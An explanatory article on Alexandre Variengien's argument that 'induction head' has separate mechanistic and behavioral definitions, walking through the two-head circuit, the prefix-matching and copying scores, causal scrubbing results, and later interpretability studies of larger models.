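# Variengien's "Some Common Confusion About Induction Heads": The Mechanistic and Behavioral Definitions

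## What the post argues, and the background it assumes

An induction head is a component that helps a transformer language model, such as GPT-3, continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared and "A" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found and named induction heads in 2021. They have since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into steps a person can follow.

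In *Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023), the interpretability researcher Alexandre Variengien complained that Anthropic had defined "induction head" in two ways and that many readers had not noticed. One definition describes a mechanism and the other a behavior. Anthropic's researchers worked out the mechanism in very small models but measured the behavior in large ones as well. A reader who confuses the two definitions will conclude that the mechanism has been worked out in large language models too. Variengien had talked to many people who believed this, and he thought they were wrong.

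The mechanistic and behavioral definitions come from different papers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed attention-only transformers with at most two layers and described the pair of attention heads that carries out induction in them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and classified a head as an induction head if it copied in the right way on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The second paper lists all 25 people who wrote the first, plus one more, which helps explain why readers assumed both papers were describing a single concept.

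### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed, commonly at about 50,000 tokens. Frequent strings get their own token, and rare ones are split into several. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which is split into five tokens.

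At every position in the text, the model produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the total (the softmax operation), so a token's probability depends on how high its logit is relative to the others. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 0.11 if it was nine tenths. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to reduce the average loss.

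A model learns in context when it uses information earlier in a text to get better at prediction or at a task, without any change to its weights. This shows up in the loss, since models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" in this sense, but many other researchers use it more narrowly, for a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

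The model turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model, the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied. It first looks up a vector for each token. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each position has its own stream, which is 768 numbers wide in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits. Because the layers only add, a researcher can pass a single component's output through the final matrix and see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers (setting aside a normalizing step that complicates the arithmetic).

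Each layer has an attention part and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") part. Only the attention part can move information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP part works on each position separately. It expands the vector, usually to four times its width, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the layer's neurons), and projects the result back down. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them, and called this a major weakness of their work. Their detailed account of induction heads therefore describes attention-only models.

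### What an attention head computes

An attention layer contains several attention heads (twelve in GPT-2 small), which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. At position $i$, where the residual stream is $x_i$, a head goes through four steps.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the stream at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by another matrix to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
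2. The dot product of $q_i$ with each $k_j$ gives a score, and a softmax over the scores gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one.
3. Each position also supplies a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head averages the values using the attention weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

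The query works like a search term, the keys like labels on files, and the values like the files' contents. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable computations. The separation matters for induction because a head can select a position based on one piece of information and copy a different piece from it.

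A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when it finds no match. In that case, the induction heads in the small models attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vectors at such default positions are small, so the head moves very little information.

A head in the first layer can use only the tokens and their positions. A head in a later layer can also use what earlier heads have written to the residual stream when computing its queries, keys or values. The mechanistic definition requires one particular connection of this kind between two heads, while the behavioral definition doesn't specify which connections exist.

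### Induction in a short text

Suppose a model has read "Mr. Dursley left for work at eight. Mrs. Durs" and must predict the next token. If the surname splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the text stops at the second "urs". An induction head at this position puts most of its attention on the earlier "ley", because "urs" came directly before it. The head then copies that token by raising its logit. The papers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A is "urs" and B is "ley".

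The head can work on a name that the model never saw in training. Models also store statistics about names in their weights, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but these aren't always enough to predict the next word. Nanda points out that "James" comes before "Cameron" and "Brown" as well as "Bond". If "James Bond" has already appeared in the text, "Bond" becomes the better guess, and the model can get that information only from the text.

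The rule also sometimes predicts the wrong word. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel before and after the period of training when induction heads form. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

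### Variengien's three claims

Variengien published the post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where much AI safety research first appears. His author page dates it to 28 March 2023. He described it as conceptual discussion and opinion, informed by six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and by exchanges with other researchers, and said he spoke only for himself. The body of the post reports no new experiments, but he knew the material first-hand. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, lists him as a co-author of *Interpretability in the Wild*. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Ann" as the next word in sentences like "When Ann and Bob arrived, Bob handed the keys to".

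Buck Shlegeris, Chris Olah, Ryan Greenblatt, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda gave Variengien feedback on drafts. Olah and Nanda co-wrote both Anthropic papers, and Elhage and colleagues credit Olah with discovering induction heads. It is not clear from the acknowledgment how far Olah and Nanda agreed with Variengien's reading of those papers.

Variengien gave the two definitions separate labels. A mechanistic induction head does induction through the two-head circuit found in small models. A behavioral induction head scores highly for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, whatever its internal mechanism. The distinction extended Chan's broader discussion of behavioral and mechanistic definitions in a companion post. Nanda's glossary had already reserved "induction circuit" for the pair of heads and "induction head" for a head with the right behavior. According to Variengien,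 every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioral one, and his argument is about the reverse inference, from the behavior to the circuit.

He begins with the circuit, which he says, crediting Elhage and colleagues, is only the minimal way to build an induction head. Other arrangements of heads can produce the same behavior. For example, if an earlier head attends further back than one token, the induction head can match on a longer prefix. In the Dursley text, it would then match a position preceded by both "D" and "urs", instead of "urs" alone. More than two heads may also take part, and the copying alone does not show which arrangement produced it.

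Variengien then argues that the two definitions are conceptually different despite the shared name. The mechanistic definition specifies which parts of the model are involved and what information passes between them, while the behavioral definition specifies neither. Variengien objects to a common way of introducing the subject, in which a writer presents induction heads as a circuit and then describes their importance to in-context learning, switching definitions in between. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough linked in the post, begins similarly. It calls induction heads a "well-studied and understood circuit" and soon afterwards mentions some evidence that they might account for most in-context learning in large models. Both statements have a basis in Anthropic's papers, and the second is properly hedged. But the circuit that is understood is the one in toy models, and the heads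 in large models were called induction heads because of their behavior.

Variengien gives the example of a head in layer 28 of a model with ten billion parameters. He considers it far too optimistic to explain how such a head works from its activity on random tokens. He concedes in a footnote that the papers do not claim otherwise and that he is sharpening the tension between the definitions. Olsson and colleagues had written that they could not fully reverse-engineer the more complex induction heads in their large models. Variengien mainly wants to correct people who cite the papers.

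Variengien's remaining claim is that a head's scores on repeated random tokens are weak evidence of what it does in general. These are randomly drawn tokens that recur in the same order, so little except induction helps with prediction. He compares the head to an MLP neuron, which nobody could characterize from a narrow sample of text because it may respond to several unrelated things, some of which may never occur in the sample. He suspects that certain heads do complicated processing on ordinary prose and fall back on induction on random text, where nothing else is useful. He still thinks the scores are a good way to find heads that are likely to take part in processing context, but researchers then have to find out what each head does.

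## The mechanistic definition: a circuit of two heads

In a model's first layer, a key can hold information only about the token at its own position. At the second "urs" in the Dursley text, an induction head has to attend to "ley" because it followed the first "urs", but a first-layer key for "ley" doesn't contain that information. A head in an earlier layer must first write it into the residual stream. One-layer models therefore do not form induction heads, and the mechanistic definition involves two heads in different layers.

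### The circuit step by step

1. The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from every position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. The stream at "ley" then holds both the token itself and the fact that "urs" came before it. The head writes this second piece of information along different directions of the vector, so later heads can read the two separately.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the current token, "urs", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Query and key match at "ley", so the head attends there.
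3. The induction head takes its value from the token "ley" itself, and its output matrix turns that value into a higher logit for "ley".

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head computes its keys from the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head uses that output to compute its queries, and in V-composition, its values. Removing the effects of V-composition barely changed the loss in their two-layer model.

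The match in step 2 can be read off the algebra. Write $e_i$ for the vector that the model looks up for the token at position $i$, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for the combined effect of a head's value and output matrices. If the previous-token head attends only to the previous position, it adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$. The induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Substituting the contents of the stream splits the score into a sum:

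$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1} \;+\; \dots$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at position $j$. The second compares the current token with the one before position $j$, and this is the term that does induction. Elhage and colleagues write it as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, where the symbol $\otimes$ keeps three operations apart:

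- $\text{Id}$, the identity, acts on the query side. It leaves the current token's information where it is.
- $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous-token head's attention pattern. It acts on the key side and moves each token's information forward by one position.
- $W$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It gives the score for each pairing of a current token with a preceding one. If the entries on its diagonal are large, where a token meets itself, the head attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token.

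Suppose, for illustration, that the matching position scores 8 and 49 other positions score 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores, giving $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ for the match and 1 for each of the others, so the match receives 2,981/3,030, or about 98% of the attention. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the maximum context length of Elhage and colleagues' models, a match with the same score would receive only 59%. It would need a score of about 11.7 to receive the same share as before.

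If "urs" has appeared twice before, the two-head circuit gives the same score to both of the tokens that followed it. Trained models often break the tie. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B give more weight to the most recent of these tokens, and others to the earliest. Some also use the tokens before the match, which the two-head circuit cannot do.

The copying in step 3 depends on another vocabulary-sized table, which lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers every token's logit. With 50,000 tokens, such a table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized both tables by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits (or, in the matching table, its own attention scores). A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but for every induction head in the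 model, the eigenvalues of both tables were overwhelmingly positive. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, which does not by itself produce positive eigenvalues, so the selection did not guarantee this result. They warned that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, and that such a matrix can still lower the logits of particular tokens it is meant to copy.

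Olsson and colleagues tested the importance of the one-position shift by building it into the architecture. In some one- and two-layer models, they let each key mix in a learned proportion of the previous position's key, so the model didn't need a previous-token head to provide the shift. Induction heads then formed at a different point in training, and the improvement in in-context learning moved to the same point.

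### Other ways to build an induction head

*Some common confusion about induction heads* first claims that this circuit is only the minimal one, a point Elhage and colleagues had already made. They reported that some other two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back, presumably to match longer prefixes through a term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$. In this term, information moves forward by one position on the query side and two on the key side, so the head compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate.

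Suppose a text contains "X A B" and "Y A C" and now reads "X A". Using illustrative numbers again, matching on "A" alone gives B and C 8 points each, so they split the attention evenly. If matching on "X" adds another 4 points to B, B gets 98% of the attention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) studied induction heads that looked redundant, using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into more interpretable features. Some of these heads seem to specialize in long prefixes and others in short ones.

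GPT-2 can perform induction without a previous-token head. It adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so a head can copy a position just as it can copy a token. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use copied positions, a method they call pointer arithmetic. Suppose the first "urs" is token 4 and the second is token 14. A head in an earlier layer attends from token 14 back to token 4, because the two are the same, and writes "position 4" into the stream at token 14. The induction head builds its query from that position, shifted forward by one to match position 5, where "ley" is. If the position vectors follow sine waves, this shift is a rotation, which a matrix can perform.

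This route uses Q-composition. Anthropic's models could not use it because they kept positions out of the residual stream. The popular rotary method of encoding position also keeps them out. *Induction heads* adds that the Q-composition version seems to form less easily, though much of this depends on the architecture.

Pointer arithmetic also shows that the mechanistic definition is not settled. Chan's companion post, *behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse ai*, includes heads that copy through either Q- or K-composition. Variengien reserves "mechanistic induction head" for the version with a previous-token head and mentions pointer arithmetic in a footnote as another mechanism. A GPT-2 head that uses pointer arithmetic is therefore a mechanistic induction head by Chan's definition but not by Variengien's, even though it also works with one earlier head.

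Other architectures need different circuits. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the position to predict contains no token to build a query from. In the models that *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined, a first-layer head copies a neighboring token into both the hidden position and the candidate positions. The induction head then compares these copies, so it uses both Q- and K-composition. Some induction heads match on the token before the hidden position, and others on the token after it.

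### A bug in the original analysis

Even the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed turned out to contain more than the minimal circuit. Their diagram of the connections between its heads showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other significant connections. Olah later published a correction that traced the error to a bug in software the team had written.

They had meant to multiply the output matrix of each first-layer head by the query, key or value matrix of each second-layer head and measure the size of the product by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). To save time, the software rearranged the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm, so it instead measured how much an induction head's query reads from the directions the previous-token head has moved information into. An induction head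 must do this, so the known circuit stood out and most other connections vanished from the diagram.

In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah considered this consistent with what the paper had said about more complex circuits. In an online discussion, he wrote more bluntly that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in this model. He added that they had chosen it as the simplest example of composition they could find, not as a representative one, and had always thought induction heads could match longer prefixes. The bug affected one diagram and leaves the algebra of the minimal circuit intact, but it means that the best-known worked example of that circuit does not show the minimal circuit alone.

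### How much of a head's work the circuit explains

Researchers at Redwood measured the gap with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces everything that should be irrelevant under an explanation with material from another text and measures how much performance remains. They studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads, and one in the first behaved like a previous-token head. The researchers measured loss only after tokens for which induction tends to predict the next token better than word-pair statistics do. This choice favored the explanation, which did worse when they included all tokens.

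The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these examples. When the researchers fed the induction heads a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation scores 100% if it recovers all of this 0.053 gap and 0% if it recovers none of it. In the simple circuit, the values come only from the attended token, the keys only from the previous-token head, and the queries only from the current token. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together.

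| Explanation | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head circuit | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 2. Lets keys and queries use the last three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact for keys and queries | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 4. Simplifies three of those heads in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

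The first refinement mostly corrects a detail of the explanation. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, which alters each token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads have presumably learned to read the altered version. The second refinement changes the algorithm by allowing matches on longer prefixes. The third recovers the most loss but explains less about what the heads do, because it leaves the previous-token head and three others unchanged. Those three mainly attend to copies of the current token, wherever they occur. The fourth refinement treats them as if they attended only to the current token itself, which recovers five points less of the loss but gives a more specific explanation.

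The previous-token head also behaved irregularly. In "I've", for example, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". These results don't seem to have surprised Anthropic. When the researchers asked some of the people who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess the first result, their guesses were close to 35%.

Adam Scherlis, also at Redwood, had earlier reported higher figures in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones and compared the increase in loss with the increase from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token prefixes added another 10 percentage points. These results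 are compatible with the 35% figure because Scherlis tested only whether a simple rule describes where a head attends, whereas causal scrubbing also tested which parts of the model supply the information.

These percentages are harder to interpret as a measure of how good the explanation is. Variengien argued that the circuit is probably the best short description of these heads but didn't know whether to call it mostly true or a small part of what they do. He referred readers to a comment by Shlegeris, who had worked on causal scrubbing and regretted having thought he could interpret its results. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," Shlegeris wrote. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but he couldn't tell whether explanations with the lower scores had minor omissions or were too incomplete to be useful. He wanted to judge explanations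 by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

### Tracing the mechanism in larger models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that induction heads in large models are also built mainly on K-composition with a previous-token head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lends this some support. It removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measured accuracy on an artificial induction task. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B, so there was little accuracy to lose in any of them. Removing the same number of random heads did not lower accuracy in Pythia or OLMo, but it cut OLMoE's to 1.3%, so the OLMoE result is weaker evidence. Experiments of this kind can show that induction depends on previous-token heads, but not what else it depends on.

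*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced connections between heads in Gemma-2 9B as the model did addition problems in which every answer was one too high. Two of the three main groups of heads were connected much as in the induction circuit, but this is a similarity only in wiring and on a single task. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in the small model but the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

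In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the problem in *Progress on Attention*, which studied an 18-layer transformer. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that could each draw on several heads. Some features clearly did induction, relying mostly on heads already known for it. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread some attention behaviors over several heads, and they also found signs of spreading across layers. If that is right, a definition that assigns induction to one pair of heads may not match how the model implements it.

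Jermyn and colleagues also tried to break attention patterns down into matching pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the induction, including some that matched on surnames or on syllables in words beginning with C or K. But the method could not reproduce the patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of features, and they said their biggest remaining question was why models attend where they do. The two-head circuit explains this for the small model.

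Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al.) introduced a way to explain an attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool built around this kind of analysis and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The paper's first example is a "fuzzy" induction head, which matches similar tokens instead of identical ones. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before.

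Four features account for most of this. On the query side, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the output side, a feature for the line break leads to one that promotes predicting a line break. The copying is therefore exact even though the matching is approximate. The key feature carries information about what came before the attended token, as the two-head circuit requires. However, the diagram leaves out the earlier components that put the information there, so it covers only the second half of the mechanism.

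The four features also come from one pair of positions in one text. Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy heads, which match words across languages or pair "aunt" with "uncle", but they give a feature circuit only for the rhyming one. The rhyming head is the only induction head among the four heads they studied closely, and its analysis went most smoothly. They only partly understood another of the four. They also warn that explaining individual examples does not yield a rule for new inputs. One of the other heads links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the feature analysis suggested that it would do so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

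## The behavioral definition: scores on repeated random tokens

Anthropic's researchers could identify the two-head circuit from the weights of a small attention-only model. That analysis is much harder in a model with dozens of layers and MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues needed another way to decide which heads counted as induction heads. They also wanted a sharper definition because their earlier paper, they wrote, had been "a bit vague." In it, they had used the term for heads with a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

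They therefore defined induction heads by literal copying alone. This left experiments to determine whether such heads also do more sophisticated things and whether they match the circuit in small models.

A head counts as an induction head if, when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head attends to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of whichever token it attends to (copying). This test doesn't require understanding the head's weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reports using it to find likely induction heads in the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, mostly from the middle layers onward.

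### The prefix-matching score

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times after a start-of-text token. From the second copy onward, every token has occurred before. The score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens right after those earlier occurrences. If the sequence has length $L$ and $R$ is the set of positions in the second and later copies, then

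$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\;\sum_{k \ge 1} A_{i,\;i-kL+1}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $k$ counts back through the earlier copies. The researchers averaged the result over ten such texts.

Take a shorter sequence, "cup red nine owl", shown twice, with made-up attention weights:

| Current token (position) | Token after its earlier copy (position) | Attention |
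|---|---|---|
| cup (5) | red (2) | 0.9 |
| red (6) | nine (3) | 0.8 |
| nine (7) | owl (4) | 0.8 |
| owl (8) | cup (5) | 0.5 |

The head's score is the average of the last column, 0.75. In the full-length test, a head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.03.

The sum over $k$ in the formula is an inference. The paper describes a plain average of the attention weights but reports scores as high as 0.94. A plain average could not exceed 0.5, because a token can have several targets (three in the fourth copy) and its weights add up to at most one. The researchers presumably added up each token's attention to its targets before averaging, or counted only one target.

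Written descriptions of the score often get the target wrong. In the pattern [A][B] … [A], the head has to attend to B, but some copies of Variengien's post give the target as the first A. A head that attends there would score zero, and GPT-2 small has such heads. Olsson and colleagues made a different mistake when they revised their paper in September 2022. They changed their description of the target from a token "preceded by the current token", which is correct, to one "followed by" it, which literally means the token before A. Their next sentence still gives the right target, the token that induction would suggest comes next, and so does Lieberum's comment.

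The random tokens rule out a simpler explanation for a high score. On ordinary text, a head could appear to do induction by attending to any earlier word that would fit well in the next position, such as a surname after "Mrs." In a random sequence, no token fits better than another, so a head can locate the right token only by using the repetition.

### The copying score

The copying test uses 25 random tokens without repetition. Olsson and colleagues passed the head's output through the model's final matrix to see how it changed each token's logit. They subtracted the mean change and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens that the head promotes. They then compared how much the head raised the logits of the tokens it attended to with how much it raised those of all the tokens in the sample. This ratio runs from 0 to 0.5, and they rescaled it to between −1 and 1.

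Rescaled copying scores are easy to misread because zero is the middle of the scale, and a head that never promoted the attended token would score −1.

Because the text doesn't repeat, the test shows only that a head copies what it attends to, wherever that is. Many heads do this without doing induction, so a head needs a high score on both tests. The researchers also left out the start-of-text token by mistake, and noted that without it, some heads that did prefix matching on real data would get abnormally low scores.

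A more basic limitation is that the copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, so no later layer can change their output. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most induction heads form in the first half of the network, and many later layers can still process their output.

### How well the scores track the mechanism

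Olsson and colleagues compared both scores with measurements from the weights. For copying, they used the eigenvalues of the head's combined value and output matrices, which are mostly positive in a head that copies. For prefix matching, they measured how consistently each earlier head attended to the previous token. They used these measurements to scale the tables that match a current token with a preceding one, then added the tables and took the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. A large positive trace means that tokens tend to match themselves.

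Both scores correlated well with their weight-based counterparts, but the researchers reported this check only for small attention-only models. The trace also covers only the simplest circuit, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys. The check therefore supports inferring the mechanism from the behavior in models where the mechanism was already known, but gives no direct support for doing so in a 13-billion-parameter model.

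Olsson and colleagues described the scores as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. The scores were less sharply distributed in their full-size models than in their small ones. Variengien suspected that they chose a continuous measure on purpose, so that a high score would mark a head for further study without establishing what it does.

Other researchers have since changed the procedure, for example by using two copies of a 100-token sequence or by weighting attention by the size of the value vectors. A score of 0.6 in one paper may therefore not be comparable to a score of 0.6 in another.

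### Heads that translate and classify

Variengien's third claim is that these scores are weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. Some of his evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who examined three high-scoring heads in their 13-billion-parameter model.

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

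The literal copying head repeats names and sentences from earlier in a text. The translation head works on passages that appear in English, French and German. As the model reads one version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word, and its attention jumps around where the word order differs. It doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. The researchers guessed that later layers have to process its output first, which might also explain why its copying score is only 0.20. That score still corresponds to a ratio of 0.30 out of a possible 0.5, so the head does a fair amount of direct copying.

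To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines that followed one of four templates, each with a numbered label. At "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal. It mostly ignores "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. Across similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with at most about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four kinds of line.

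The prefix-matching scores don't reflect these differences. The head that seems to copy literally has the lowest score of the three, and the head with the most abstract behavior has the highest. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to test the two more abstract heads on translation or classification.

### Four heads in GPT-2 small

Variengien's other example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of name prediction. To continue "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to", GPT-2 small has to predict the name that occurs only once. Two of the heads involved, 5.5 and 6.9 (the first number gives the layer), attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". They behave like induction heads, and their keys depend on two previous-token heads, as in the two-head circuit.

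The circuit uses these heads to signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred, not to predict "went" again, which would not help here. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads, including 9.6 and 9.9, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

To test which part of the signal mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction heads and the heads that detect duplicate tokens with output from sentences with altered position information. This lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as interfering with the heads that carry the signal onward did. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. These heads contribute almost entirely position information to this task, whereas the copying score measures how strongly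 a head promotes a token.

On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the twenty that contributed most to predicting the next token. Going by the paper's plots, Variengien also put 9.6 and 9.9 in the top 10% on both measures, or roughly the top 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A head can rank that high without a high absolute score, especially if few heads do induction.

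The name movers are better evidence for his claim than heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend where induction predicts and are unusual only in how their output is used. In the example, the last word is "to", and "the" followed an earlier "to", so a head doing literal induction would attend to "the". The name movers instead gave the correct name an average of 59% of their attention across the whole set of sentences.

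The test can also miss heads. When a reader asked whether some induction-like heads might stay inactive on random tokens, Variengien mentioned unpublished experiments on GPT-2 small. He and his colleagues had replaced the distant context in a head's input with text from elsewhere and measured how much worse the model predicted. Some heads with low induction scores depended heavily on context. He gave no figures and said it was unclear what these heads do, so they may or may not be doing a form of induction.

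### Is induction a fallback?

Variengien suspects that some high-scoring heads use induction only when random tokens leave them nothing else to use, but he did not test this.

Olsson and colleagues had considered two explanations. A head might always find something similar earlier in the text and continue by analogy. Literal copying would then be a special case, just as translating English into English is the same as copying it. Alternatively, a head might copy literally when it works directly from the tokens, and do something more abstract when earlier layers supply more abstract representations, such as one in which an English word and its French equivalent are similar.

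These ideas overlap with the fallback hypothesis, but they imply that the random-token test is more informative. The test shows a simple instance of what a head always does if the head runs one general procedure, but it may show something the head rarely does on real text if induction is only a fallback.

Olah took a position close to the first of these in the online discussion where he acknowledged misunderstanding the two-layer model. The discussion was about research on narrow sets of text and was not a reply to Variengien's post. Another participant had suggested that Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads was an example of such research, since the heads also do an unknown amount of other work. Olah moderately disagreed because he thought most induction heads were primarily induction heads, though some might have minor additional functions.

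He also distinguished between describing a component too narrowly and finding that it does several unrelated things. For example, a researcher might decide that a neuron detects golden retrievers and later find that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds. The description was wrong, but the neuron still detects a single feature. On this view, a head that matches longer prefixes or words with similar meanings is still an induction head, and only the original description needs widening. This fits the translation head well, but it fits the name movers less easily because they select a name by eliminating the repeated one.

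Olah's evidence came from looking at what these heads did on many random examples from the training data, which he said he had not done rigorously. In the same discussion, he described a contrasting case from Anthropic's early days. He had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and a plausible account soon began to emerge. The account failed when he returned to the full range of training text, where the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things.

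Repeated random tokens are an even narrower kind of text than arithmetic, so this warning applies to the behavioral scores too. Olah based his confidence in induction heads on ordinary text, not on these scores. He could accept everything Variengien says about the limits of the test and still expect most high-scoring heads to do mainly induction.

### Separate heads for tokens and meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, provided evidence relevant to both views. They looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to write "w", a head might already make "ax" more likely as the following token. Such a head is probably copying the whole word.

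To measure this, they took each head's output from a text with a repeated sequence, inserted it into a text without the repetition, and recorded how much this raised the probability of a word's second token. They then repeated the procedure with random tokens, measuring the probability of the next token instead. The two procedures ranked mostly different heads at the top, and their scores were not correlated.

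The heads that copied random tokens generally had high prefix-matching scores. The "concept" heads, which copied words, tended to attend to the end of the upcoming word instead of its first token. Their prefix-matching scores were no higher than about 0.20, so a search for high scores on random tokens would miss many of them.

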